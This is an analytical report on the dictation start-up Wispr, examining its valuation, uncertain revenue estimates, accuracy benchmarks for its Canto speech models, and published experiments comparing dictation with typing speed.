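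Use at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, shows the same difference between users and contracts. Wispr's August announcement refers to "people at almost all" of them. In November, Flow had users at 270 of the 500, but Wispr had only 125 enterprise customers in total, so at least 145 of those 270 had not signed up as companies. An employee can install the free version without asking anyone, or pay for Pro personally, as several of Acrew's partners did before their firm invested.

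The statement that people at all the Fortune 500 companies use Flow is consistent with very different amounts of revenue. One Pro subscription at each company, at $12 a month, would bring Wispr $72,000 a year. If each company instead bought 1,000 seats at $18 per seat per month, the Growth plan's list price with yearly billing, the total would be $108 million a year.

Payment records could settle some of this. According to Fortune, Brex, which issues business credit cards, ranked software vendors using card and bill payments from more than 35,000 customers. Ramp (2026), a Brex competitor, publishes similar lists based on transactions at more than 50,000 businesses. Such records show whether an employer pays for Flow and how much, but they miss employees who use a personal card. Ramp's growth list ranks vendors by the absolute number of customers they add, so a tiny company can't top it just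 by doubling its customer count.

### The search for a revenue figure

The only revenue figure in circulation for Wispr is about $10 million a year, and it is poorly supported. GetLatka's *Wispr Flow revenue, valuation & funding* gives that figure as an estimate as of October 2025 and states that Wispr has not published its own. YesPress claims annual recurring revenue of more than $10 million for the same month, but the two figures may well have a common origin, in which case the second does not confirm the first.

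GetLatka's page also has errors in its funding data. It lists the Series B as a $260 million round completed in May 2026, when Wispr was still negotiating, and puts total funding at $315 million instead of $361 million. Sacra, which has published revenue estimates for several other voice companies, gives Wispr's funding and its November valuation but no revenue figure.

The following table therefore uses assumed revenues. For each one, it shows the $2 billion price as a multiple of revenue, the revenue a year earlier if it had grown 39-fold, and the number of Pro subscriptions at $144 a year needed to produce the current revenue.

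| Assumed annual revenue | Price as a multiple of revenue | Implied revenue a year earlier | Equivalent Pro subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 80 | $0.6 million | 174,000 |
| $50 million | 40 | $1.3 million | 347,000 |
| $100 million | 20 | $2.6 million | 694,000 |
| $200 million | 10 | $5.1 million | 1.4 million |

If the $2 billion excludes the new cash, the multiples are 14% higher.

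YesPress also reports that 19% of users convert to paying. If this applied to three million users, 570,000 people would pay, and at $144 each Wispr would take in $82 million a year. The $2 billion price would be 24 times that revenue. But companies often calculate conversion only among people who complete a free trial. If Wispr did the same, the share of all users who pay would be lower than 19%.

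If GetLatka's estimate of $10 million in annual revenue is right, investors valued Wispr at 70 times revenue in November 2025, when they priced it at $700 million. If revenue grew 2.5 times a quarter, it would have reached an annual rate of about $63 million in April 2026, shortly before Bloomberg reported talks at $2 billion, and $156 million in July. A $2 billion price would have been 32 times revenue in April and 13 times in July, so the multiple depends heavily on which month's revenue one uses.

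If the growth claim is true, Wispr's revenue rose about sixfold in the two quarters after the November round, while its valuation nearly tripled. Investors in the spring were therefore paying less than half as much for each dollar of revenue as they had in the autumn, whether or not the $10 million figure is right. They may have expected growth to slow, or they may have thought the autumn price was too high for a company with so little revenue.

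Revenue also leaves out costs. Sacra notes that Wispr pays licence fees for other companies' language models and that its cloud costs rise with use, so every free user costs money. In June 2025, when Wispr had 18 employees, Mehta (2025) reported in *Wispr Flow raises $30M from Menlo Ventures for its AI-powered dictation app* that Kothari thought the company was close to profitability at its growth rate then. GetLatka counts 50 employees by October, and Wispr has since opened a research lab.

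### Other voice companies

Revenue estimates for voice companies are easier to find than current valuations. The Next Web gives an estimate for ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, and GetLatka gives one for Willow, a dictation start-up. Sacra's *Pocket at $27M annualized revenue* covers Pocket, Plaud, Otter.ai and Abridge, and Asplund's *Recall.ai at $31M/year growing 211% YoY* covers Recall.ai.

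| Company | Product | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices and speech tools | About $600 million |
| Plaud | Recording device with AI notes | $250 million |
| Otter.ai | Notetaker | $100 million, up 56% in a year |
| Abridge | Notes of medical appointments | $100 million, up 900% in a year |
| Recall.ai | Meeting recording for software developers | $31 million, up 211% in a year |
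| Pocket | Recording device with AI notes | $27 million, four months after starting from zero |
| Willow | Dictation | $550,000 |

The Next Web writes that Wispr "is being priced against" ElevenLabs, the voice company that is furthest along. Wispr's $2 billion price is a little over three times ElevenLabs' annual revenue. That would be modest if Wispr had as much revenue as ElevenLabs, but Wispr would need 4.2 million Pro subscriptions to earn $600 million a year from them alone.

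Otter.ai is the more instructive comparison because it also offers a free version and sells to individuals and companies. *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth* (Dina, 2026) reports that it has more than 40 million users, including teams at over 86% of the Fortune 500. Otter's $100 million in revenue is therefore about $2.50 per user per year. If Wispr earned the same amount from each of three million users, its revenue would be $7.5 million, and its $2 billion price would be 267 times that. The 19% conversion rate implies about $27 per user, eleven times as much. A count of users, or of Fortune 500 companies where some people have an account, can therefore support almost any view of Wispr's price.

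Otter raised $320 million, slightly more than Wispr, but its money came from General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund, which normally finances a company's sales and marketing in return for a share of the revenue from new customers, rather than buying stock. Such a deal does not set a valuation for the company. It must also be based on how reliably past customers have paid, whereas an investor in Wispr's shares can bet on a product that does not exist yet. Two other voice start-ups, Bland and Fish Audio, raised about $50 million each in the summer of 2026.

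A comparison of price with revenue has to come from outside the voice industry. In *$1.5B/year corporate card neolab*, Asplund puts Ramp's annual revenue at $1.5 billion, up 89% in a year, and its valuation at $44 billion, or 29 times revenue. At the same multiple, Wispr would need $69 million in revenue to be worth $2 billion. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth, so they could accept less revenue from Wispr if they expected its growth to last. But they might want more because Ramp's revenue is already large, while Wispr's may come mostly from individuals who can cancel their subscriptions at the end of the month.

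### Growth from a small base

Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the wealth-management firm Cerity Partners, doubts that Wispr's growth will last. "The value may be there if the growth rate survives", he told Reuters, in a comment that Outlook Business quotes most fully. He calls triple-digit quarterly growth from a small base the easiest number in venture capital to produce for a few quarters and the hardest to sustain once a company runs out of early adopters.

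If Wispr's revenue grew 39 times in a year to the assumed $100 million, it would have started at $2.6 million, the equivalent of 18,000 Pro subscriptions. That is plausible for June 2025, when Wispr reported tens of thousands of downloads of its new iPhone app. To reach $100 million, it would have had to add about 680,000 subscriptions. Growing 39 times again the next year would bring revenue to $3.9 billion and require 26 million more.

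Fast growth from almost nothing is also common among AI companies. Pocket went from zero to $27 million in four months, according to Sacra. The Next Web compares Wispr with Higgsfield, which raised $400 million in the same week after its annualised revenue rose from $20 million to $700 million in a year. That 35-fold growth is close to Menlo's figure for Wispr, but Higgsfield started from a larger base and so ended with more revenue.

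Forerunner, one of Wispr's investors, replies that 90% of growth has come by word of mouth, with almost no paid marketing, and that more than 70% of users still use Flow after 12 months. In a statement carried by Pulse 2.0, Kraning adds that individual employees brought Flow into most of these large companies while Wispr had hardly any salespeople.

If these figures hold for paying customers, 70% renew each year and the average customer pays for about 3.3 years. At $144 a year, that comes to $480 per customer, and Wispr would have spent very little to win each one. But Forerunner's number covers users, and Forerunner doesn't say whether they pay or how often they have to dictate to count as retained.

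The retention figure is also a poor answer to Schulman because it can only cover people who joined at least a year earlier. When Kothari gave Mehta the same 70% in November 2025, those people had joined by November 2024, about seven weeks after Flow's public launch. The user base grew 100-fold over the next year. In August 2026, if Menlo's growth figure is right, the customers of a year earlier had brought in at most about 3% of current revenue. These are the early adopters Schulman has in mind. Investors set the price without knowing how long the customers behind the other 97% would stay.

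The evidence on word of mouth is better because it describes how the recent growth happened, but it probably makes that growth look cheaper than it was. Three free months of Pro cost Wispr $45 in list-price revenue, which a company would not normally record as paid marketing. Self-referrals like Wu's can also be counted as new users who heard about Flow from a friend, and outsiders cannot tell how common self-referrals are.

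Wispr is also changing how it finds customers. It has hired a chief revenue officer who built up sales to large companies at Watershed and Procore, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Sales teams are expensive, and large customers take longer to decide than an individual with a credit card. Deedy Das of Menlo thinks companies building AI applications have to win on growth, retention and monetisation, Carey reports. Wispr's investors have published figures for growth and retention, but not for how much the average user pays.

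### What a private price can show

The $2 billion valuation comes from one transaction, in which investors paid $280 million for between 12% and 14% of Wispr, and it assumes that every other share is worth as much as theirs. In a private round, people who think the company is overvalued can only decline to take part, whereas on a stock exchange they could sell its shares or bet against them. Wispr needed only enough willing investors to raise $280 million, so the price reflects the opinion of the more optimistic ones.

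The $2 billion price is still some evidence about Wispr's revenue, because investors who put in this much money normally see the figures that outsiders have to guess at. If revenue were only a few million dollars, it would be hard to explain why so many firms agreed to this price. But the firms may have invested for quite different reasons, some to own part of a growing dictation business and others for a small chance of owning whatever replaces the text box.

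An investor could also reasonably pay this price while thinking that Wispr will probably fail. Suppose the investor wants an average return of 25% a year for five years. The stake then has to triple in value on average, which puts the company at about $6 billion. A 30% chance of $20 billion and a 70% chance of nothing gives the same average.

The price does not depend on speech replacing the text box either. If Wispr reached ElevenLabs' revenue of $600 million and buyers then paid ten times revenue, Wispr would be worth $6 billion. That revenue would require 4.2 million Pro subscribers, all of whom could be people who dictate emails into ordinary text boxes.

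## Tests of how accurately the software hears

People will keep paying for dictation only if they rarely have to correct it. On the day of the funding announcement, Wispr said Canto, its first in-house speech recognition model, would cut errors from more than 30% of words to between 5% and 10% in the hardest conditions, with background noise, wind, music or heavy accents. In everyday use, the company expected people to edit 30 to 35% fewer dictations.

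The first claim is also an admission that Flow, the product customers had at the time, was getting more than three words in ten wrong in difficult conditions, as The Next Web points out. The Next Web doubts that people build habits around such a product. Wispr (2026) explained in January that Flow combined several speech recognition models, so much of the weakness probably came from other companies' technology. The technology news site SiliconANGLE adds that Canto was not yet part of Flow on the day of the funding.

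The 30% error rate covers only the worst conditions, so it does not describe everyday use. Suppose a person says 5% of their words in those conditions and the error rate for the other 95% is 3%. The overall error rate is then 4.35%. If Canto cuts the 30% rate to 7.5% and the 3% rate stays the same, the overall rate falls to about 3.2%. Cutting errors in the worst conditions by three quarters would therefore cut total errors by only about a quarter.

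Even with Canto, dictation beside a busy road would need frequent correction. By the earlier calculation, only about a third of 20-word messages are free of mistakes at a 5% error rate.

The claim about editing was a forecast. If Flow's reported zero edit rate of 90% is the share of dictations left entirely unedited, reducing the number of edited dictations by a third would raise it to about 93%.

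### The September 2026 evaluation

Wispr published its main test of Canto on 17 September 2026. For the test, the company randomly sampled 10 hours of English dictation across apps and purposes from more than 2,300 Flow users, all of whom had data sharing switched on. That averages less than 16 seconds per person, or about 40 words at 150 words a minute. Human transcribers wrote the reference transcripts. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, so Canto could not do well simply by having learned particular voices.

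Canto had the lowest word error rate (WER) in a comparison with models from Google, OpenAI, AssemblyAI and Deepgram. Wispr later put Canto's English WER at 3.2%, according to TecStudio's *Wispr Flow lança modelo Canto-2 e reduz erros de ditado* (2026). That figure probably comes from the same recordings or very similar ones. Ten hours of speech contain about 90,000 words at 150 words a minute, so a WER of 3.2% means about 2,900 errors. With so many words, chance should have little effect on the ranking unless two models were very close.

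Wispr also assembled a three-hour "challenge set" from recordings likely to make dictation fail. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the large general model that Wispr considers too slow for live dictation, made the fewest errors on the full set. Canto came second, ahead of all the other real-time models. The company then looked at three kinds of recording separately:

| Recordings | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech with traffic, wind or other voices nearby | Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate |
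| Whispered speech, or speech far from the microphone | Canto tied for the lowest |
| Dictations of one or two words | Canto tied for the lowest, but all models had their highest error rates here |

Very short dictations are hard because the model has no surrounding sentence to help it choose between similar sounds, and because each mistake has a large effect on the error rate. If a user says "Thanks, Bryan" and the software writes "Thanks, Brian", the error rate for that message is 50%.

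These results support only part of the funding-day claim. Canto did better than other real-time models in hard conditions overall, but Gemini beat it on noisy recordings, which were central to the claim. Wispr does not include heavy accents, which Kothari had also listed in August, among the conditions it describes for the challenge set.

The evaluation also included three public English datasets. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook passages, while FLEURS and Common Voice are mostly recordings of people reading prepared sentences aloud. Canto tied for the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech and was competitive on the other two but did not lead on either. The models got no hints about expected names or topics in these tests.

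Canto's lead disappears on the public datasets, the only part of the evaluation that outsiders can repeat. Wispr fairly objects that these datasets use speech read aloud, which is a poor substitute for dictation because people who are dictating pause, start again and change their minds.

### How Wispr trained Canto

Open Magazine's *Listening Post* reports that Canto has 2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wispr started with a model already trained on millions of hours of speech and text, then trained it in two more stages.

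In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a recording with a correct transcript and learns to predict each word in turn. This teaches it to transcribe, but the feedback covers only one word at a time. In use, the model continues from the words it has already written, including any wrong ones, and the user sees only the complete transcript.

The second stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores complete transcripts. The model writes several versions of the same recording, and the training software gives each one a reward, a number that reflects its quality. It then compares each reward with the others in the group:

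advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model transcribes a ten-word sentence four times, making one, two, two and five errors. If the reward is one minus the word error rate, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.75. The differences from the mean are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.25, and their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, is 0.15. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Training then makes the first three transcripts more likely, especially the first, and the last one much less likely.

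The division makes the size of the advantages independent of how good the group is. Rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.95 produce the same four advantages, so the model still gets a strong signal when all its attempts are nearly right. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model has no better or worse one to learn from.

Wispr likewise describes the advantage as a comparison with the rest of the group. It defines the reward more broadly than this example does, as a score for how well a transcript meets the training objective. Under that definition, a company could penalise a wrong name more than a missing "the".

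Researchers outside Wispr also use this method, GRPO. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, a 2025 paper on models that take in speech and return text, explains that GRPO does not need the separate "value model" that some other methods train to estimate how good an output will be. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025), Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues at Amazon applied GRPO with rewards based on simple rules. They wanted to overcome weaknesses of word-by-word training, including language models' tendency to write things that nobody said.

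If competitors can use the same method, Wispr's advantage has to come mainly from its recordings of real dictation, as its investors argue. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt how long that advantage will last. They adapted a speech model to banking with synthetic speech, because real recordings are expensive and subject to privacy law. GRPO improved the model far more than supervised fine-tuning on the same synthetic speech did. But synthetic speech still differs acoustically from real recordings, so a company with millions of real dictations keeps some advantage.

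### The limits of Wispr's test

Wispr chose the recordings, the competitors and the measure. The choice of competitors matters most because the September comparison left out ElevenLabs, whose Scribe v2 model had led an independent ranking in February. Canto may be more accurate than Scribe on Flow's dictations, but this test provides no evidence of that.

The recordings also favour Canto. Wispr used different speakers for training and testing, but it trained Canto for the same kinds of microphone, room and message that appear in the test, while the other models were built for many purposes. This advantage is reasonable in a test of which model works best inside Flow, but it makes the result a weaker guide to which model is most accurate in general.

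A sample of Flow users also leaves out some of the people for whom Flow worked worst, since they are the most likely to have stopped using it. People whose accents the older models handled badly, for example, may have given up. The sample also excludes enterprise customers, who share no data, so medical and legal vocabulary may be rare in it. The main test covers only English.

Finally, word error rate ignores cleanup and treats all mistakes as equally serious. VoiceCodeBench, a test by besimple.ai that Vals AI presents, also measures whether software can complete a task using the transcript. One wrong character in an email address sends a summary to the wrong place, even if the rest of the transcript is perfect. This kind of test would be more relevant to voice-to-outcome.

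The 3.2% error rate is also hard to reconcile with the claim that 90% of dictation needs no edits, if that claim counts whole messages. If errors occurred independently, only 52% of 20-word messages would have none. The real share could be much higher, because errors tend to cluster in a few bad recordings, many dictations are shorter than 20 words, and cleanup can fix some mistakes.

### Canto-2 and the problem of names

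Wispr released a successor, Canto-2, on 24 November 2026. The word error rate in English fell from 3.2% to 2.7%. The company again tested on a random sample of Flow dictations and reported that Canto-2 had the lowest error rate of the models it tested.

Wispr says Canto-2 is ten times the "scale" of the first model, but TecStudio notes that the company did not specify what it measured. If it meant parameters, Canto-2 has about 20 billion, and the tenfold increase would have removed about 16% of the remaining errors in English. It may have done more for other languages.

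The larger improvement is in names and specialist terms. Releasebot's *Wispr Flow Release Notes* (2026) reprints Wispr's explanation of why these are difficult. If a model is given the name of a user's colleague Carrie, it is more likely to spell her name correctly, but also more likely to write "Carrie" when the user says "carry this over". Wispr trained Canto-2 to use such words only when the speaker says them. It gets 69% of the hardest names and terms right, up from 41%, without inserting more of them where they don't belong. It gets 92% of the easier ones right, even when a user's personal dictionary has 1,000 entries.

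Getting the hardest terms right may matter more to a user than half a percentage point of word error rate, because a wrong client name can embarrass the sender and a missing article usually doesn't. But if 69% of those terms come out right, 31% still come out wrong, and Wispr chose which terms count as hardest.

### Earlier accuracy claims

Before Canto, Wispr claimed a much larger lead. Sacra's *Wispr Building In-House ASR* relays error rates of 10% for Wispr, 27% for OpenAI's free Whisper model and 47% for Apple's dictation. The fall from 10% to 3.2% does not show how much Flow has improved, because Wispr may have tested on quite different recordings each time.

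An error rate of 47% would mean that Apple's software got nearly every second word wrong. Other tests found much lower rates. In July 2026, Inscribe, whose app includes Apple's speech engines and three versions of Whisper, ran all of them on 5,559 LibriSpeech recordings. Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026) reports that Apple's new engine had an error rate of 2.12% on the clean half and 4.56% on the harder half, compared with 9.02% and 16.25% for the older engine.

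Audiobooks are easier to transcribe than dictation, so Inscribe's test does not prove Wispr's figure wrong. Wispr may have chosen very difficult recordings. It may also have scored raw transcripts against the text that speakers wanted to send. That method gave a flawless transcript of the message to Bryan's colleague an error rate of 43%. Wispr's 47% could therefore reflect missing cleanup more than misheard words.

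Wispr's comparisons of finished text have changed too. Its web page *You’ve tried dictation. This is different* gives zero-edit rates of 90% for Flow, 71% for OpenAI, 63% for ElevenLabs and 52% for Siri. Wispr's November 2025 press release also gave 90% for Flow, but only about 10% for tools such as Siri. Apple's dictation may have improved between the two tests, or Wispr may have changed its method. The web page also describes Flow's output more cautiously, as ready to send "a majority of the time".

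### Independent rankings

Independent rankings cover most of the models that Canto competes with. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 first with an error rate of 2.3%. Gemini 3 Pro followed at 2.9%, Mistral's Voxtral Small at 3.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.1%. The test combined speech addressed to AI voice agents, recordings from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli) and company earnings calls (Earnings22). In the same ranking, Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 4.2%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. By September, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 had reached second place, with an error rate of 2% according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*.

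Artificial Analysis also ranks models that transcribe while a person is still speaking, which is closer to what Flow needs. Pugh (2026), in *Introducing Ink-2*, published results from June for the voice company Cartesia, whose own model came first overall:

| Real-time model | Speech to voice agents | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
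| AssemblyAI U3.5 Pro Realtime | 3.6% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Deepgram Flux | 6.7% | 4.9% | 11.4% |

A different model leads in each column, so the overall winner depends on how much each kind of speech counts. Cartesia is first with equal weights, but ElevenLabs would be narrowly ahead if speech to voice agents counted for half the score and the other two for a quarter each. A company can therefore come first more easily on recordings it selected itself.

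The other main ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard, on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the ranking covered more than 60 models and 11 datasets in October 2025, and that its code is public so that others can repeat the tests. The paper also warns that no single dataset, and no single measure such as word error rate, is enough. In March 2026, the Canadian company Cohere took first place with an average word error rate of 5.42%, ahead of Scribe v2, according to The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*.

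Scribe v2 ranked first in one test with an error rate of 2.3%, but in another it ranked below a model with an error rate of 5.42%. Error rates from different tests are not comparable, so Canto's 3.2% on Flow dictations cannot be compared with these figures.

There appears to be no independent test of Canto or Canto-2. Wispr itself ran Canto-2 on Hugging Face's multilingual test and calculated that the result would have put it third on 9 November. TecStudio reports that the official ranking still did not include Canto-2 on 25 November. Because the test is public, outsiders should be able to check this claim, unlike the results from Flow's private recordings.

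### Outside tests of Flow

Several outsiders have tested Flow itself, but the most detailed test comes from a competitor. Superwhisper, which makes another dictation app, ran Flow on eight datasets on 3 August 2026, before Canto. It played the recordings through the real app and collected the text, with cleanup off so that it could score the output word for word. Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026) gives these averages:

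| System | Word error rate | Supplied names and terms recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Superwhisper S1 Voice | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.5% | 91.0% |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 7.8% | 90.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.2% | 87.6% |
| Wispr Flow | 8.7% | 62.5% |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 10.1% | 83.3% |

Superwhisper chose the datasets and came first, so its ranking deserves the same caution as Wispr's. Superwhisper's *Wispr Flow (raw)* (2026) also reports results for individual datasets, which are more informative. Flow got 3.5% of words wrong in audiobook passages but 11.0% in unscripted English, which is closer to dictation. In recorded meetings, where people talked over one another, it got 10.6% wrong.

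Flow's worst result was in recognising names. It missed more than a third of them, even though the testers had supplied the names as custom vocabulary. This supports Wispr's decision to concentrate on names in Canto-2. It also shows that the older Flow was behind its competitors on a task the company advertises as a strength.

On earnings calls, Flow's error rate was 8.6% without supplied vocabulary and 16.2% with it. Wrongly inserted names don't appear to explain the difference, since the accompanying scores imply that about 98% of the names Flow wrote were correct. This assumes that Superwhisper used the usual formula for its F-score, which combines missed names with false ones. The recordings in the test with supplied vocabulary may have been harder. In sentences built around names that sound like ordinary words, the same calculation implies that only about 81% of the names Flow wrote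 were correct, so false insertions were a real problem there.

Aqua Voice, another competitor, reported error rates on dictated emails of 0.9% for its own model, 10.5% for Flow and 17.8% for Apple. But in a more recent comparison that mentions Canto, Aqua Voice writes that no test has directly compared its app with Flow, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier result.

An anonymous review site that claims to have no ties to vendors reports two error rates for Flow, 5.1% in *Best AI Dictation Apps in 2026* and 3.7% with light cleanup on in its detailed review, by YesPress. The site's tests use synthetic voices, so they are a poor measure of how well Flow handles accents, background noise and hesitation.

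### Accents and mixed languages

In January 2026, Wispr acknowledged that Flow's accuracy could fall with very strong or mixed accents. There is little outside evidence on this. In Superwhisper's test, Flow got 3.8% of words wrong when Australians read sentences aloud. It got 8.6% wrong on earnings calls, where speakers had accents from around the world, but those calls also contain many company names and financial terms, so one can't attribute the higher rate to accents.

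The first Canto was less accurate in languages other than English. Across the 14 languages that Wispr tested, including Spanish, French, Hindi and Mandarin, its average error rate was 9.9%, about three times the English rate. Canto-2 reduced the average to 6.3%. If English is one of the 14 and each language counts equally, the average for the other 13 fell from about 10.4% to 6.6%. Speakers of those languages would still get more than twice as many errors as English speakers.

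Many people also change language within a sentence, which can make an error rate misleading. Kothari's example is Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Hindi speakers normally write Hindi in the Devanagari script but expect Latin letters when they use Hinglish. If someone says "tum kya kar rahe ho" ("what are you doing") and the software writes all five words correctly in Devanagari, the error rate is 100% when the reference transcript is in Latin letters. It is zero when the reference is in Devanagari, although the user may not want to send the message in that script.

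Wispr claims that Canto-2 has the lowest Hindi error rate of any multilingual model on Hugging Face's test. It also claims that the model follows switches between Hindi and English without instructions, but it gives no error rate for this, and there seems to be no outside test of Flow on mixed-language speech. Kothari quotes praise for this ability from the basketball player Domantas Sabonis, who grew up with English, Spanish and Lithuanian and invested in the round.

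## Experiments that compare speaking with typing

Even perfectly accurate dictation is worth paying for only if it saves time or improves the result. Wispr advertises Flow as "4x faster than typing", but the speeds it compares, 220 words a minute with Flow and 45 on a keyboard, would make Flow nearly five times as fast. The company's *Speak 4x Faster Than You Type* uses lower figures, at least 150 words a minute for speaking and 40 for typing, and promises documents three to four times as fast. Both comparisons leave out the time people spend deciding what to say and checking and correcting the text.

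Researchers have compared speaking with typing for decades, mostly for ordinary writing, so their results are mainly relevant to the claim that speech will replace typing but text fields will remain. A few recent studies look at spoken prompts to AI, but none tests voice-to-outcome.

### Early experiments on dictation

In 1999, Karat and colleagues at IBM tested three speech recognition products on native English speakers who could type well. The participants first trained the software to recognise their voices, then copied passages from a novel and composed replies to questions. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* reports that the fastest users spoke 107 words a minute but produced only about 25 a minute after correcting errors. At those rates, corrections took more than three quarters of the time.

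The average user in the same experiment was much slower. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) cites speeds of 13.6 words a minute for copying by voice and 7.8 for composing by voice, compared with 32.5 for a keyboard and mouse.

The results depended heavily on how people made corrections. If they corrected by voice, the software could mishear the correction, creating another error to fix. In another IBM experiment from 1999, Lewis found that people made corrections three times faster when they could also use a keyboard and mouse, and produced 63% more correct words a minute. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, still reported that users spent much more time correcting errors than dictating.

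Karat's participants also said they usually knew when they had made a typing error but were much less confident of noticing a speech recognition error. Errors are still easy to miss with cleanup, which introduces its own.

Poor recognition may not have been the only obstacle. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) describes an early experiment by Ogozalek and colleagues in which a hidden typist stood in for the speech recogniser. People who composed letters by speaking did no better than people who typed them.

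### Three times as fast on a phone

By 2016, speech recognition had improved enough to reverse Karat's result. Ruan and colleagues asked 48 university students, half of them native speakers of English and half of Mandarin, to copy short phrases on an iPhone 6 Plus in a quiet room. Each student entered 50 phrases by voice and 50 on the touchscreen keyboard, with autocorrect on. Deep Speech 2, made by the Chinese technology company Baidu, transcribed the speech, and the students could fix its mistakes by voice or by typing. Two of the five researchers worked for Baidu at the time.

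| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Typing speed (words a minute) | 52 | 43 |
| Speaking speed before correction | 179 | 185 |
| Speaking speed after correction | 153 | 123 |
| Errors left in typed text | 0.35% | 1.22% |
| Errors left in spoken text | 0.55% | 2.06% |

Speech was therefore about 2.9 times as fast in both languages, even counting the time spent on corrections, but it left slightly more errors. The researchers first circulated the paper under a title that began *Speech Is 3x Faster than Typing*. They describe the result as an upper bound, because they had removed noise, movement and distraction. The English phrases averaged only 28 characters and had no punctuation.

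The way the researchers calculated speed also favored speech. They timed each phrase from the first sound or keystroke, which leaves out preparation, and then averaged the speeds. That average overstates overall speed when speeds vary a lot, as they did for speech. For example, someone who enters one ten-word phrase at 200 words a minute and another at 50 has an average speed of 125, but the 20 words took 15 seconds, which is 80 words a minute.

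*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), a much larger study, measured typing speeds on computers. Its 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences, mostly on physical keyboards. They averaged 52 words a minute, but the slowest tenth typed fewer than 26 and the fastest tenth more than 78. The volunteers came from a website that offers typing tests and courses, and most were young, so the general population may be slower. People who type on phones with both thumbs average about 38 words a minute, according to Discover Magazine's *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up to Their Parents’ Keyboard Typing*.

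If a person speaks 150 words a minute, speech is at least four times as fast as typing only if they type 37.5 words a minute or fewer. Wispr's claim is therefore about right for someone typing with their thumbs. The ratio is 2.9 for the average typist in Dhakal's study and below 2 for the fastest tenth. None of these comparisons includes time spent on corrections. Wispr's figure of 220 words a minute for speech looks too high for most people. *How productivity improves in hands free continuous dictation tasks* puts normal speaking speed at 125 to 150 words a minute, and Ruan's students reached only 179 when they read short phrases aloud.

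### Copying a sentence and composing one

Researchers often have participants copy text because everyone then enters the same words, and any difference from the original is an error. When people compose their own text, some take longer to think than others, and only the writer knows which words they intended. But people rarely dictate to copy something, so copying experiments measure only part of writing, which is how fast people can enter words.

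Speech may also have less of an advantage when people are composing text. Ruan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that speaking uses the same mental resources as solving problems. A typist can start a sentence without knowing how it will end and change the beginning along the way, but doing this aloud produces a false start.

Foley and colleagues tested this with 28 fluent English speakers on a Google Pixel 3 phone. In the first session, participants saw three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and composed a short sentence that connected them. They did this 20 times by voice and 20 times by typing. At least a day later, they copied sentences that they or other participants had composed. The researchers started timing each task when it appeared on the screen.

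| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Composing: preparation | 11.0 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Composing: entry and correction | 8.2 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Composing: total | 20.8 seconds | 29.2 seconds |
| Copying: total | 9.3 seconds | 16.9 seconds |

When composing, people spoke 3.3 times as fast as they typed (117 words a minute against 35), but speech was only 1.4 times as fast in total time because people needed twice as long to prepare what they were going to say. The spoken total also includes an average delay of 1.7 seconds before the words appeared.

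After composing their own sentences, 12 participants preferred speech and 14 preferred typing, compared with 27 who preferred speech after copying. Participants rated speech as less physically demanding in both tasks, but their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration for composing did not differ significantly between speech and typing. Some said they had to think of the whole sentence before speaking, and several thought their typed sentences were more creative.

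This is probably the best evidence on whether speech saves time in everyday messages, but it comes from phones. The sentences averaged 58 characters, or about 12 words, which would take 13 or 14 seconds to type on a computer at 52 words a minute. With the same preparation time as on the phone, the total would be about 19 seconds, slightly less than by voice. If composing slowed typing as much as it did on the phone, the total would be about 26 seconds. Speech might therefore save an average typist a few seconds on a short message, or nothing.

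No published experiment appears to compare typing on a computer with current AI dictation for composing real messages and include the time spent preparing, checking and correcting. That experiment is most needed to test Wispr's advertised speed, because Flow began as an app for computers.

### How many errors cancel the time saved

A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Assume that a message has 100 words, that its author types 50 words a minute and speaks 150, and that each correction takes 10 seconds. Typing the message takes 120 seconds. The time to dictate it, in seconds, is:

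time = 40 + 10 × number of corrections

Speech starts with an advantage of 80 seconds, which eight corrections use up. If every wrong word needs its own correction, the results are as follows:

| Words wrong | Time by voice | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 seconds | 80 seconds faster |
| 5% | 90 seconds | 30 seconds faster |
| 8% | 120 seconds | The same |
| 10% | 140 seconds | 20 seconds slower |
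| 30% | 340 seconds | 220 seconds slower |

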